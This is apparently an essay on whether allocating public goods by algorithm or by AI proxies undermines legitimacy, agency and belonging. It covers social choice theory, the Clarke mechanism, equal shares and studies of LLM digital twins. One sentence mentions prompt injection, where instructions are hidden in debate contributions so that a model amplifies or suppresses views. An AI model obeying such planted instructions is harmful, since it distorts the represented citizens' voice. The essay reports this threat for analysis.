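# Political legitimacy, agency and belonging as objections to allocating public goods by algorithm

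## What is the dispute about?

Algorithmic allocation means using a computed rule to decide who gets which public resource, without an official or assembly deciding the particular case. Governments already use computed rules to allocate some school places and welfare payments. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have made it possible to imagine more ambitious systems that would identify citizens' preferences and divide public money to suit them. Critics argue that even if the money goes to the right places, legitimacy, agency and belonging can suffer when citizens and their representatives no longer decide. Most of the argument comes from political philosophy, though parts of it depend on surveys and experiments.

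### One budget, decided twice

Suppose a city of 200,000 people has $12 million to spend and three possible projects: a branch library, a walk-in clinic and a park on a disused rail yard. In one version, the city council decides. It holds two public hearings, where a nurse tells parents who came to speak for the park that patients in the eastern districts wait six weeks for an appointment. Some of the parents change their minds. Councillors trade amendments and vote five to four to give $6 million to the clinic, $4 million to the library and $2 million to a smaller park. The residents who wanted the big park have lost, but they know which five councillors voted for the split, and the next election is in eighteen months.

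In the other version, the city divides the $12 million without a hearing or a vote. It runs a system that goes through residents' survey answers, messages to city offices and records of which services they use. The system estimates how much each resident would value each project and computes the division with the highest total value. The result is $6 million for the clinic, $4 million for the library and $2 million for the park, and the money goes out the same afternoon.

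Both versions produce the same buildings, so anyone who cares only about the buildings should be indifferent between them, or prefer the system because it spared everyone two evenings in a school hall. The critics think the residents still lost something when the system decided. The dispute is about what they lost and how much it should count.

### Goods, preferences and algorithms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that, for economists, a public good is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for anyone else) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it). National defence is the textbook case. In everyday speech, public goods are whatever the government provides, and much of that doesn't meet the economist's definition. The city's park comes close, at least for people who live nearby. An appointment at the clinic is both rival and excludable,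 because only one patient can have each slot and the receptionist can turn people away. The same is true of school places and cash benefits. The clinic does produce a public good in the strict sense as a by-product, since every bus passenger benefits when fewer people on board are infectious.

Both senses of "public good" matter to the dispute because people lose out differently under each. Nobody can opt out of a strict public good or choose a different amount of it, so residents who wanted a big park get the same small one as everyone else. With a clinic slot or a school place, some people get it and others go without.

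A preference is a person's ranking of the options, or a valuation that also records how much more they value one option than another. Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one collective choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that assigns a collective decision to each possible combination of votes. The simplest example is majority rule between two options. Each vote for a motion counts as 1 and each vote against counts as −1. The motion passes if the sum is positive and fails if it is negative, and a sum of zero is a tie. The council's five-to-four vote gives a sum of 1.

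Defined this way, an aggregation rule is only a mapping from inputs to outputs, and different sets of instructions can produce the same mapping. If engineers built a system that, for every possible set of wants, returned the same budget a council would have reached, the theory of aggregation would treat the system and the council as the same rule. The critics must therefore be objecting to something that this way of describing decisions leaves out.

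An algorithm is a procedure explicit enough for a machine to carry out. The simplest kind is a fixed rule, such as paying a heating benefit to every household below a certain income. Matching procedures pair people with places, using the applicants' rankings and the priorities that a school or housing office has set. Predictive scoring uses a statistical model of past cases to estimate something about a person or a district, such as the chance that a patient will soon need a hospital bed. The resource is then allocated according to the score. Language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text, can work with what people write in their own words.

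Language models make the city's system look feasible. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, cited research in which such models inferred political preferences from as little as a single tweet. They suggested that, if a system modelled people's beliefs accurately enough, a government could hold an "election" on every decision, with AI agents casting the votes. Each agent would be an AI proxy, a model that predicts one citizen's political choices and votes or negotiates in that citizen's place. Researchers had already piloted the idea for allocating food, where fairness and efficiency conflict. Summerfield and colleagues called the use of proxies in high-stakes settings controversial and warned against a slide into "algocracy", or government by algorithm with humans wholly or partly excluded from decisions.

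Even in an algocracy, somebody writes the rule. A person or a firm decided that the city's system should maximise total value and what would count as evidence of value. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) treat the specialists and companies who design such systems, as well as the officials who use them, as holding power over the people affected. An algocracy removes the human decision about each particular case, and with it the occasion for residents to argue about that case.

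### Having a right to decide and seeming to have one

Legitimacy is about why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do (Bagg and Knight, *Legitimacy*, 2014). The word has two senses that are easy to confuse. Normative legitimacy is having the right to make binding decisions for others, while perceived legitimacy means that the people affected believe someone has that right. The sociologist Max Weber used the perceived sense, in which a regime is legitimate when its participants hold certain beliefs about it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). Philosophers mostly use the normative sense, and they disagree about what it requires. John Rawls held that just institutions are always legitimate, though legitimate ones may be unjust. Philip Pettit allows that a state could impose a perfectly just order in the wrong way and be illegitimate for that reason.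 The city's system could be a small example of this.

People can be wrong about whether an institution's power is legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public thought well of until their misconduct came out. They expect the gap between perceived and actual legitimacy to be wider for automated decisions, because a computed result looks objective and because people stop questioning what they deal with every day. A few theorists separate belief from legitimacy less sharply. David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs, so those beliefs matter to his test, but popular approval alone doesn't satisfy it.

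The same distinction applies to agency. Citizens have political agency when they take a real part in making decisions, whether or not they feel that they do. The feeling is called political efficacy. Arzheimer's *Political Efficacy* (2008) traces the concept to a 1954 definition by Campbell, Gurin and Miller. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, divides it into internal efficacy (people's sense that they can understand politics and take part) and external efficacy (their sense of having a say in what government does).

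External efficacy, the sense that the political system lets people like oneself have a say, is low. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports that, on average across 33 member countries surveyed in 2025, 31% of people were confident that they have such a say and 52% were not. Switzerland, at 65%, was the only country where more than half were confident. Four in ten people trusted their own ability to participate, yet 68% thought that voting has a moderate or significant influence on what government does. People who feel they have a say also report more trust than people who do not, and the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) puts the gap at 47 percentage points. This association does not show which produces the other.

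None of these figures measures how much say people really have, so the 31% might be realistic or too gloomy. They do provide a more realistic baseline for comparison, though. In the same survey, 40% said that elected officials do not care what people like them want, so a real algorithm would often replace something less attentive than the council in the story. If a city using the algorithm sent each resident a letter explaining how their wants had shifted the budget, external efficacy scores could well rise, even though residents decided no more than before.

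Belonging is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean having the standing of a full member of the political community, whom others must take into account in common decisions, or it can mean feeling at home there. A foreigner who can't vote may feel at home in a country where a citizen with every legal right feels like a stranger.

These distinctions determine what support a claim needs. The claim that an algorithm has no right to set the budget is about value, so it needs an argument, and a poll showing 80% approval would not refute it. The claim that residents would resent the system is about attitudes, so it needs empirical evidence. People in this debate often confuse the two kinds of claim. "Citizens would never accept it" sounds like a principle but is a prediction, and a critic who relies on it alone has no objection left if citizens do accept the system. Some arguments need both kinds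 of support. Someone who values elections because they secure losers' consent (acceptance of a decision by those who wanted a different one) has to show that elections do secure it and that consent won in this way is worth having.

### Two pictures of politics

The disagreement about the city rests on two ideas of what politics is. One treats it as a device that turns existing wants into outcomes. A convenient starting point for this idea is the political scientist David Easton's description of a political system as the interactions "through which values are authoritatively allocated for a society", though his own view was less crude. According to *General Theory in Political Science* (1972), a critique of his work, Easton's "values" are valued things of any sort, including the observance of religious or cultural norms. *A systems analysis of political life* (Easton, 1965) devotes whole chapters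 to how wants become political demands and how culture regulates the process.

Easton calls a policy "authoritative" when the people it applies to consider that they must or ought to obey it, whether from conviction, habit or fear. Rasmussen (1970), in *Some Comments on the Concept of the Political System*, stressed that an allocation people treat as binding is authoritative whoever made it, which is why no description of medieval politics can omit the church. By that standard, the city's system is an authority as soon as residents treat its budget as binding. The residents also remain a "political community" in Easton's sense, which is only a group of people jointly associated in some process of allocation, with no particular cohesion. These definitions are useful for describing how societies work, but they don't establish whether anyone ought to obey.

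Futility Closet's *By the People* (2025) describes the philosopher Richard Wollheim's image of democracy as a machine that takes in citizens' preferences at intervals and produces a choice. Wollheim objected to this picture by asking why a person who fed in one choice and got back another should "feel any obligation to accept it". He was writing about ordinary voting, long before anyone could build the machine. His question is a problem for democrats as well as engineers, because merely counting votes does not resolve it either.

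On the other picture, people form a common will through politics and, by doing so, stand in a certain relation to one another. Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, contrasted democracy as the aggregation of preferences with democracy as open discussion leading to an agreed judgement. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, observed that normative theorists widely hold that democracy requires reasoned discussion, while formal theorists have concentrated on aggregation. For many defenders of this picture, the relation that matters is equality. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that some people always end up living with decisions they dislike, and that the real objection is to some people deciding for others. They say democracy avoids this by giving each citizen equal influence.

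The two pictures can be combined, as they were when the council talked for two evenings and then voted by show of hands. The activity picture also depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Harrison (1998) pointed out in *Democracy* that mutual discussion respects people equally only if they come to it with equal power and liberty, and in most cities they do not. If the parents could get a babysitter and the patients from the eastern districts could not, the hearing was less equal than it looked.

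### The objections, and a fair test for them

The legitimacy objection is that a computed allocation, however good, cannot rightfully bind people who never authorised it. The agency objection is that when a system infers and satisfies citizens' wants, they have their common affairs settled for them and no longer make together the rules they live under. The belonging objection is that people become full members of a political community partly by deciding things together, and that efficient delivery of services cannot give them that standing.

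The objections from political legitimacy, agency and belonging are supposed to apply even to an algorithm that allocates public goods well, so each needs testing against an algorithm that does. Governments have made serious mistakes with automated systems, and those mistakes are good reasons to distrust the next one, but a complaint about errors no longer applies once somebody fixes them.

Whether the objections hold even when an algorithm allocates better than the council depends partly on a long-running dispute in political philosophy. Instrumentalism is the view that only the quality of its results justifies a way of governing. If that is correct, the objections fail whenever the algorithm gets better results. Proceduralism is the view that a fair democratic procedure has value apart from its results. Stone and Mittelstadt argue against instrumentalism by pointing out that you may be a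 far better investor than your impulsive friend, and care about your friend's welfare, and still have no right to run your friend's finances. In their view, accuracy, fairness and efficiency bear on how someone uses power but don't settle who is entitled to hold it. The example shows that competence is not enough, but it is less helpful for the city's case. The friend's money has an obvious owner, while the $12 million belongs to everybody, and someone or something has to decide how to spend it on behalf of people who disagree.

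The phrase "allocates well" also raises a difficulty. In the story, the system matched the council's budget, which reflected what some parents came to want after listening to the nurse. A system that relied on what the parents wanted that morning would have built a bigger park. To match the council, the system had to predict what they would want after a hearing that never took place.

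## How would an algorithm allocate public goods, and what speaks for it?

The city's system has to find out what residents want and turn those wants into a budget. Economists had exact answers to parts of the budgeting problem long before language models existed. They also explained that finding out what residents want is hard because people often have good reason to hide it from whoever divides the money.

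### How much of a public good is enough?

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson set out the condition for providing the efficient amount of a strict public good, meaning the amount at which nobody can gain from a change without somebody else losing. With an ordinary good such as bread, each person buys loaves until the next one is worth no more to them than its price. Street lighting doesn't work that way, because everyone on the street gets the same lamps. Samuelson's condition therefore adds the residents' valuations together. The community should keep adding units until

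MV₁ + MV₂ + … + MVₙ = MC

where MV is the value that each of the n residents puts on one more unit (the marginal valuation) and MC is what that unit costs (the marginal cost).

Suppose three households share a lane and each lamp costs $100. They value a fourth lamp at $60, $30 and $20, or $110 in total, so it is worth having, although no household would buy it alone. They value a fifth at $40, $25 and $15, or $80 in total, so they should stop at four.

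Nobody can apply the condition without knowing the valuations, and the households have reason to misreport them. If each pays in proportion to the value it reports, the household that values the lamp most can report $50 instead of $60, pay less and still get the lamp. If all three pay the same whatever they report, a household that wants the lamp can report $500. Samuelson concluded that no decentralised system of prices could solve the problem.

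### A tax on changing the outcome

In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke published a partial solution, known as the Clarke or pivotal mechanism. Everyone reports what a project is worth to them minus their share of its cost, and the project goes ahead if the reports add up to more than zero. Anyone whose report changes the outcome is "pivotal" and pays a tax equal to what the change costs everybody else.

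Suppose a project costs 90, and three residents, Ana, Ben and Carla, would share the cost equally. They value the project at 70, 20 and 10.

| Resident | Value | Share of cost | Net value | Sum of the others' net values | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 30 | +40 | −30 | 30 |
| Ben | 20 | 30 | −10 | +20 | 0 |
| Carla | 10 | 30 | −20 | +30 | 0 |

The net values add up to +10, so the residents build the project. Without Ana the total would be −30 and they would not build it, so Ana is pivotal and owes a tax of 30. The total would stay positive without Ben or without Carla, so neither owes a tax.

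None of the three can gain by lying alone. Ana gains 10 from the project (70 minus the cost share of 30 and the tax of 30). Exaggerating would change nothing, because Ana's tax depends only on what Ben and Carla report, and understating by enough to stop the project would lose Ana the 10. Carla could block the project by reporting a net loss of more than 30, but would then be pivotal and pay a tax of 30 to avoid a loss of 20.

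To keep residents reporting honestly, Ana's tax of 30 has to leave the group. Suppose it were split equally between Ben and Carla, who lose from the project. Expecting this, Carla could report a net loss of 29 instead of 20. The project would still go ahead, by a margin of 1, but Ana's tax would rise to 39 and Carla's half of it from 15 to 19.50. Sending the 30 outside the group prevents this, but it takes more from the three residents than the project gave them, since the project is worth only 10 more than it costs.

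The mechanism is also vulnerable to collusion. If Ben and Carla agree to each report a net loss of 100, the project fails and neither pays anything, because either report alone would have blocked it. And because the mechanism measures preferences in money, a rich resident's mild wish can outweigh a poor resident's urgent need.

Inferring people's valuations instead of asking for them could avoid these defects, but people would still have a reason to mislead the software. A system that could work out from past behaviour what a lamp was worth to each household would need no tax. However, people would learn which behaviour it used and could adjust that behaviour. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses mathematically how people might strategically choose what to reveal to an AI system that represents them.

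### Sharing out a fixed budget

Many cities let residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget, a practice called participatory budgeting. One rule funds the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) calls this rule the simplest and most common, but "highly suboptimal" at giving groups their proportional share.

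Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100. Six live in the north and approve three northern projects costing 30 each. Four live in the south and approve one southern project costing 40. If the city funds the projects with the most votes first, it spends 90 on the three northern projects, and the remaining 10 is too little for the southern one, so the four southern voters get nothing.

The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here 10, as virtual money to spend only on projects they approve. As *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) explains, the method simulates voters forming coalitions to "buy" projects, and it drops any project whose supporters cannot afford it together. Of the remaining projects, it funds the one with the lowest ratio of what the largest contributor pays to what that contributor gains. A common simplification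 measures the gain by the project's cost. Six supporters can each pay 5 for a northern project costing 30, a ratio of 1/6. The four southerners would each pay 10 for a project costing 40, a ratio of 1/4. The method therefore funds two northern projects first, which leaves the northerners with nothing for their third. The southerners then spend their 40 on their project. This uses the whole budget of 100, with 60 spent in the north and 40 in the south.

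The northerners could complain that their third project had six supporters and lost to a project with four, but they had already used their share. This limit gives the case for computed rules some moral weight, because an assembly of the same ten people, voting on one project at a time, could have followed every procedure correctly and still given the north everything by majority vote.

Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, turned the idea of a fair share into two formal conditions that protect groups of voters with common interests. They knew of no existing rule that met either condition, and they constructed a simple one that meets one of them and can be computed quickly. In actual elections, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending*, equal shares spends only 45% of the budget on average, because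 supporters are too scattered to pool enough money. One remedy is to raise everyone's virtual allowance a little and rerun the calculation, repeating this until the result would exceed the real budget. Somebody has to choose both the rule and the remedy, and Arrow's theorem implies that no way of combining rankings meets every reasonable demand.

### Replacing the ballot

Under equal shares, people still fill in ballots. More ambitious proposals replace the ballot with data or with software that predicts how a person would vote.

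In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a personal software representative, to reduce the role of human politicians or even replace them. As Lechterman describes it in *The Perfect Politician*, citizens would answer surveys and share data with their bots, which would learn their political preferences and negotiate with one another to draft and approve laws. Such software could address a drawback of political parties. A party offers a bundle of policies, which saves voters the effort of judging each one, but a voter who likes a party's health policy and hates its transport policy has to take both. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), software takes over the work of judging each policy, so citizens could have a say on each proposal separately without reading them all.

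In the 2018 book *Future Politics*, Jamie Susskind described a "data democracy" that does without the personal representative. As Lechterman recounts it, a central system would gather data from people's daily lives, such as their travel, purchases, searches and metabolic rates, and build a detailed, constantly updated picture of what the public wants. Susskind imagined politicians using this picture when making laws. Lechterman points out that if politicians only process preferences, a computer could do so more reliably. An obvious weakness is that data on late-night scrolling and impulse buying may reflect people's vices more than what they value.

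Virtual democracy is narrower and easier to specify. Kahng (2021), in *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*, describes a version in which people build models of their own views on one recurring decision. They can choose between pairs of imaginary cases and let a program learn the pattern, or they can assign points to each factor that should matter. When a real case comes up, every model ranks the options and a voting rule combines the rankings. Kahng's project tested this on food donations using the Borda count, which, with three options, gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. The choice of rule matters because predicted votes contain errors. If a model wrongly swaps two neighbouring options, each one's total changes by only one point, and scattered errors tend to cancel. In Kahng's analysis, the Borda count was robust to errors of this kind, while rules that always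 follow the majority between each pair of options were not.

Language models make it possible to build AI proxies that can represent people on questions nobody has foreseen. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful definition of success, by which a proxy represents someone well if the group reaches the same decision it would have reached with that person present. A proxy could therefore get many of a person's opinions wrong and still meet this definition, as long as the errors never changed a decision.

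*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that already works along Hidalgo's lines. An AI agent interviews its user and writes a memory file about the user's views. The agent later joins debates by itself, states an opinion on the user's behalf, and may propose a statement for the whole group. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the platform then recalculates the result. When the researchers wrote the paper, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

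### How well can software predict a citizen?

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested the central assumption, that a model can predict a person's policy choices, with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained language models on half of the volunteers, using each person's age, sex, education, location, political leaning and choices. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.7% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

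The models mostly beat a simple party rule, which assumes that left-wing voters always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. They also scored between 65% and 77% when both proposals came from the same candidate, a case where the party rule makes no prediction. But in this test the models had no data on any choices by the people whose choices they predicted, only on what sort of person each one was, so they were less personal than "digital twin" suggests.

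The group's overall ranking of proposals was easier to predict than any one person's choices. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how often the whole group preferred each proposal. Adding a model's predictions for some of the volunteers outside that sample raised the figure to about 75%. The group result is the more encouraging one for a budget, which depends on totals. But some models changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the two options, and Gudiño and colleagues judged that the models of 2024 were not ready for real use.

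Newer work gives the software far more information about each person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, and they answered the test questions again two weeks later. In the November 2026 version of the study, a current language model predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Guessing the most common answer for everyone would be right 59.3% of the time. The model scored 60.4% when given only a person's demographics, and 72.8% when given the interview and the other survey answers. Participants repeated their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most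 common answer and matching people's own consistency.

It did less well when participants played economic games for real money, including one about contributing to a public good. The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of what people did in these games, and the models kept predicting more calculating behavior than people showed. This is a serious problem for allocating public goods by simulation, because the system would have to predict, among other things, how willing people are to contribute.

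*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes digital twins of 2,058 Americans that predicted answers with about 72% accuracy, or 88% of the participants' own consistency. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes in 19 studies and found an average correlation of 0.20, although the twins had learned from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Both results can be true, because if most people answer a question the same way, a twin can be right most of the time without predicting which people will answer differently. A personal representative would make a difference for the people who do.

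How well AI voters match human choices also depends on the type of ballot. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, found a match of 84.5% in American presidential elections. In a participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland, where voters spread points or approvals over many projects, the match fell to 28% for a survey ballot and 5.7% for the real vote. Newer models may do better than the older ones in that study. The winning projects matched much better than the individual ballots did, at about 70% under equal shares and a similar proportional rule. This is partly because equal shares funds many cheap projects, which stay on the list when a few votes change. When the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, equal shares still produced a closer match than choosing by vote totals, but by a smaller margin.

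Predicted totals are accurate only if the individual errors cancel out, and *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) shows how they can fail to cancel. Two language models each predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly for 5,141 voters in the 2020 American election, and came within about three points of the overall result. But both overstated the Democratic share among Native American voters by more than 13 points, though this figure is based on only 89 people. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also understated the Democratic share among men by more than 10 points, and across three elections it predicted a gap between men and women about three times as large as the real one.

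Asking the same model five times didn't help, because it made the same mistakes each time. An instruction to represent the voter's ethnic community fairly more than doubled Claude's error for Native American voters, from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Leaving gender out of the voter's profile cut the largest gender error by 42% without making individual predictions significantly worse. A city using such a system could report high overall accuracy and still be wrong about an entire group of residents.

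### Options that nobody proposed

The methods so far choose from a list of existing options. The council in the story also invented an option, a smaller park, which was probably not on anyone's list at the start. Generative social choice is an attempt to automate that step. In *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), participants describe their views in their own words. A language model then writes new statements that a given group of participants should like, and predicts how much each participant would agree with any statement, including one that nobody has seen yet. A voting procedure uses these statements and predictions to select a short list of statements.

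The procedure aims at the same kind of fairness as equal shares. If 100 people will get five statements, any 20 of them with sufficiently similar views have a claim to one. The researchers prove that the procedure meets this standard if the language model answers perfectly. Real models don't, so the researchers also tested it with people. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reports that in a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". That is impressive on a subject where compromise is rare. But the test measures whether people recognise their own opinion in a statement, while a budget also requires them to share one pot of money.

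### Why supporters want it

The strongest argument for automation is that it can use more information about people's preferences than voting does. An election gives each citizen one choice every few years among bundles of policies, and even a referendum records only yes or no. If Ana, Ben and Carla had voted on their project, they would have rejected it two to one, although it was worth 100 to them in total and cost 90. A system with information about how much people care can identify projects like that, as well as projects that a majority slightly prefers but that would badly hurt a few people.

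Supporters also point out that proxies don't get tired of voting. Turnout in participatory budgeting is usually very low, and the people who stay away are not a random sample. Majumdar and colleagues found that AI stand-ins recovered more of the full-turnout result when they represented voters with little interest in politics than when they represented voters picked at random. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) also reports that, in groups that vote repeatedly, models trained on absent members' past votes made the outcomes more proportional. However, people can also tire of supervising their proxies, and those who don't check them can't know whether the proxies still represent them. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever corrected one. The agents also tended to sound alike when they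 acted on their own, and in one debate 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

An automated politician is hard to bribe, as Lechterman notes, and nobody can trade votes for favours with a published formula. But whoever supplies the models and the text they read gains an opportunity to steer the allocation in their own favour. Gudiño and colleagues think a market with many suppliers offers some protection, but warn that several models are trained on secret data, which leaves room for manipulation. Gudiño-Rosero studied a cruder threat called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a contribution to a debate so that the model amplifies one view or suppresses another.

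Automation could also make treatment more equal. Only people who can attend a hearing get to speak at it, whereas a system that models every resident would count them all, and under equal shares each would have the same amount to spend. But their proxies might not be equally good. In the Brazilian study, every model predicted liberal and college-educated people more accurately than others. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, also found that agents had more influence when they were instructed to be wordier or less cooperative, so a resident who knows how to instruct an agent could gain the kind of advantage that confident speakers have at a hearing.

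Low and colleagues observe that citizens' assemblies are slow and expensive and reach only a small part of the population at a time. A model can consider an additional decision at very little cost. In Prabhu's study, 746 people tried agents that deliberated about AI policy on their behalf. Most would rather have taken part themselves, but the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, between giving input to a single AI model and taking part directly. Such agents could be a good option for decisions on which the city would never have held a hearing.

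The last claim, that an algorithm can spare the public from voters' mistakes, is hard to reconcile with the first. A proxy that copies a resident faithfully will also copy the resident's errors, and if it corrects them, it no longer simply reports what the resident prefers. Supporters can avoid this conflict by separating what people want from what they believe will achieve it. Residents might want shorter waits at the doctor's and wrongly think that the eastern districts have no problem. The system could accept their aim and take the facts from the clinic's records, which is roughly what the nurse did for the parents at the hearing. Lechterman imagines a bolder machine, an "algocrat" that would also judge which preferences deserve to count. Its budget could differ from anything the residents had asked for, and its makers would have to defend that budget by arguing that the machine was right.

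## Do citizens have fixed preferences that a neutral rule can combine?

Nearly every method described so far treats residents' preferences as existing facts about them, like their ages. Software finds these preferences, well or badly, and a rule combines them. But politics may partly create the preferences, and the rule may add something the residents never asked for.

### Shopping and voting

Social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine preferences, takes as given who the people are, what the options are and what each person prefers. In *The Market and the Forum*, the social theorist Elster (1986) argued that this makes voting look too much like shopping. A shopper who prefers rye bread to white doesn't have to explain why, because the choice affects only the shopper. A resident who prefers the park to the clinic is also choosing for patients in the eastern districts, who may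 reasonably ask where that preference came from.

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't get, and philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. In the fable Elster uses, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Anyone who counts only preferences has to conclude that the fox loses nothing by going without. But the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because they are out of reach, so its opinion can't justify keeping them there. In the city, some patients may have faced six-week waits for so many years that they no longer try to book, and they might tell a survey that a clinic isn't a priority. A system that relied on their answers and bookings would register little demand and direct the money elsewhere, even though years of neglect had caused the low demand.

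Other preferences come from habit, or from copying the neighbours. Some are objectionable because of what they aim at, however they arose. A resident might back the park mainly to stop the city from putting a homeless shelter on the rail yard, and a system that adds up what each outcome is worth to each resident would count that hostility in full. Ignorance is a more ordinary defect. Before the hearing, the parents who wanted the big park did not know how long the patients waited.

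Data on behaviour make the confusion between shopping and voting worse, because they mostly record people as consumers. Someone who drives to work every day because of how the streets are now may still vote for a bus lane because they think the streets should change. A system trained on that person's journeys might recommend more parking. Data on behaviour also capture impulses, such as the late-night scrolling mentioned earlier. People answering surveys can claim to care about things they would never pay for, but they can also disown their impulses.

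According to Keat, the environmental philosopher Mark Sagoff goes further, arguing that values are a different kind of thing from preferences and that cost-benefit analysis is wrong to count them as preferences. A resident who says that the city owes sick people prompt treatment is making a claim that others can dispute, and a dollar figure such as $40 expresses that claim poorly.

If some preferences are defective, somebody may have to decide which ones count, and that power would attract people who would abuse it. Elster looked for a way to avoid this in the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which people revise their own preferences through public debate. People at a hearing have to offer reasons that others could accept, so they can't argue for a project by saying it would raise the value of their own house. The theory predicts that they will come to believe the reasons they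 keep offering.

Elster sympathised with this theory but raised seven objections to relying on it. People with time to spare would dominate the discussions. Groups can talk themselves into errors that their members wouldn't have made alone. People may adopt the majority's view out of conformity, so Elster would trust a decision more if a minority had voted against it. Time is also limited, often most severely on the most important issues, so even a good discussion usually has to end in a vote. Elster's argument counts against taking preferences as given, but it still allows for aggregating them.

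### Three projects and no winner

Even if the discussion is over and nobody's ranking has any of these defects, there may be no answer to what the residents want. Suppose they fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Library | Clinic | Park |
| 2 | Clinic | Park | Library |
| 3 | Park | Library | Clinic |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the library to the clinic, groups 1 and 2 prefer the clinic to the park, and groups 2 and 3 prefer the park to the library. Whichever project the city picks, two-thirds of the residents would rather have one of the others. The French mathematician Condorcet described this pattern, called a voting cycle, in the eighteenth century.

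A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the council first chooses between the library and the clinic and then puts the winner against the park, the park wins. If it starts with the clinic and the park, the library wins. As long as everyone votes sincerely, the project that enters last wins. In the first case, Group 1 could stop the park, its last choice, from winning by voting for the clinic in the first round, but then the result would depend on who had thought of voting insincerely.

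In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns any rule that turns the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into one collective ranking. It sets five conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
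- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

No rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options fails the second, as the example shows. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, never produces a cycle but fails the fourth, because moving the park up or down in people's rankings can change whether the library finishes ahead of the clinic.

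In the 1982 book *Liberalism against Populism*, the political scientist William Riker argued that voting can't reveal a popular will and that democracy should aim only to let voters remove officials. As Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014) recounts in *Empirical social choice*, Riker held that every voting method violates some reasonable standard of fairness, and that different methods can give different results from the same preferences. A result therefore depends partly on the method, and usually nobody can tell how much.

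If there is no popular will, the system can't find it and the council can't claim to express it, which is awkward for both sides of the dispute about the city. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Mackie recalls an acquaintance telling him that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless, and that China therefore needed a paternalistic dictatorship.

Mackie's main reply is that cycles hardly ever happen. Early calculations made them look common by assuming that every possible ranking is equally likely. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that cycles may become rather rare when voters can be indifferent between options or when groups of voters think alike. In *New dimensions*, a later chapter of the book, Mackie notes that cycles are rare in both simulations and real cases, and that Riker eventually conceded that cycles nobody has contrived are quite rare. Cycles do seem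 to occur, however. Kurrild-Klitgaard describes an analysis of polls from Romania's 2009 presidential election, which found that voters very probably preferred Antonescu to Băsescu, Băsescu to Geoană, and Geoană to Antonescu. Băsescu won the run-off with 50.33% of the vote.

Mackie's reply is convincing about cycles, but Riker's other point doesn't depend on them. Mackie gives rankings for 100 voters that can be applied to the city's three projects.

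| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Library | Clinic | Park |
| 35 | Park | Clinic | Library |
| 25 | Clinic | Park | Library |

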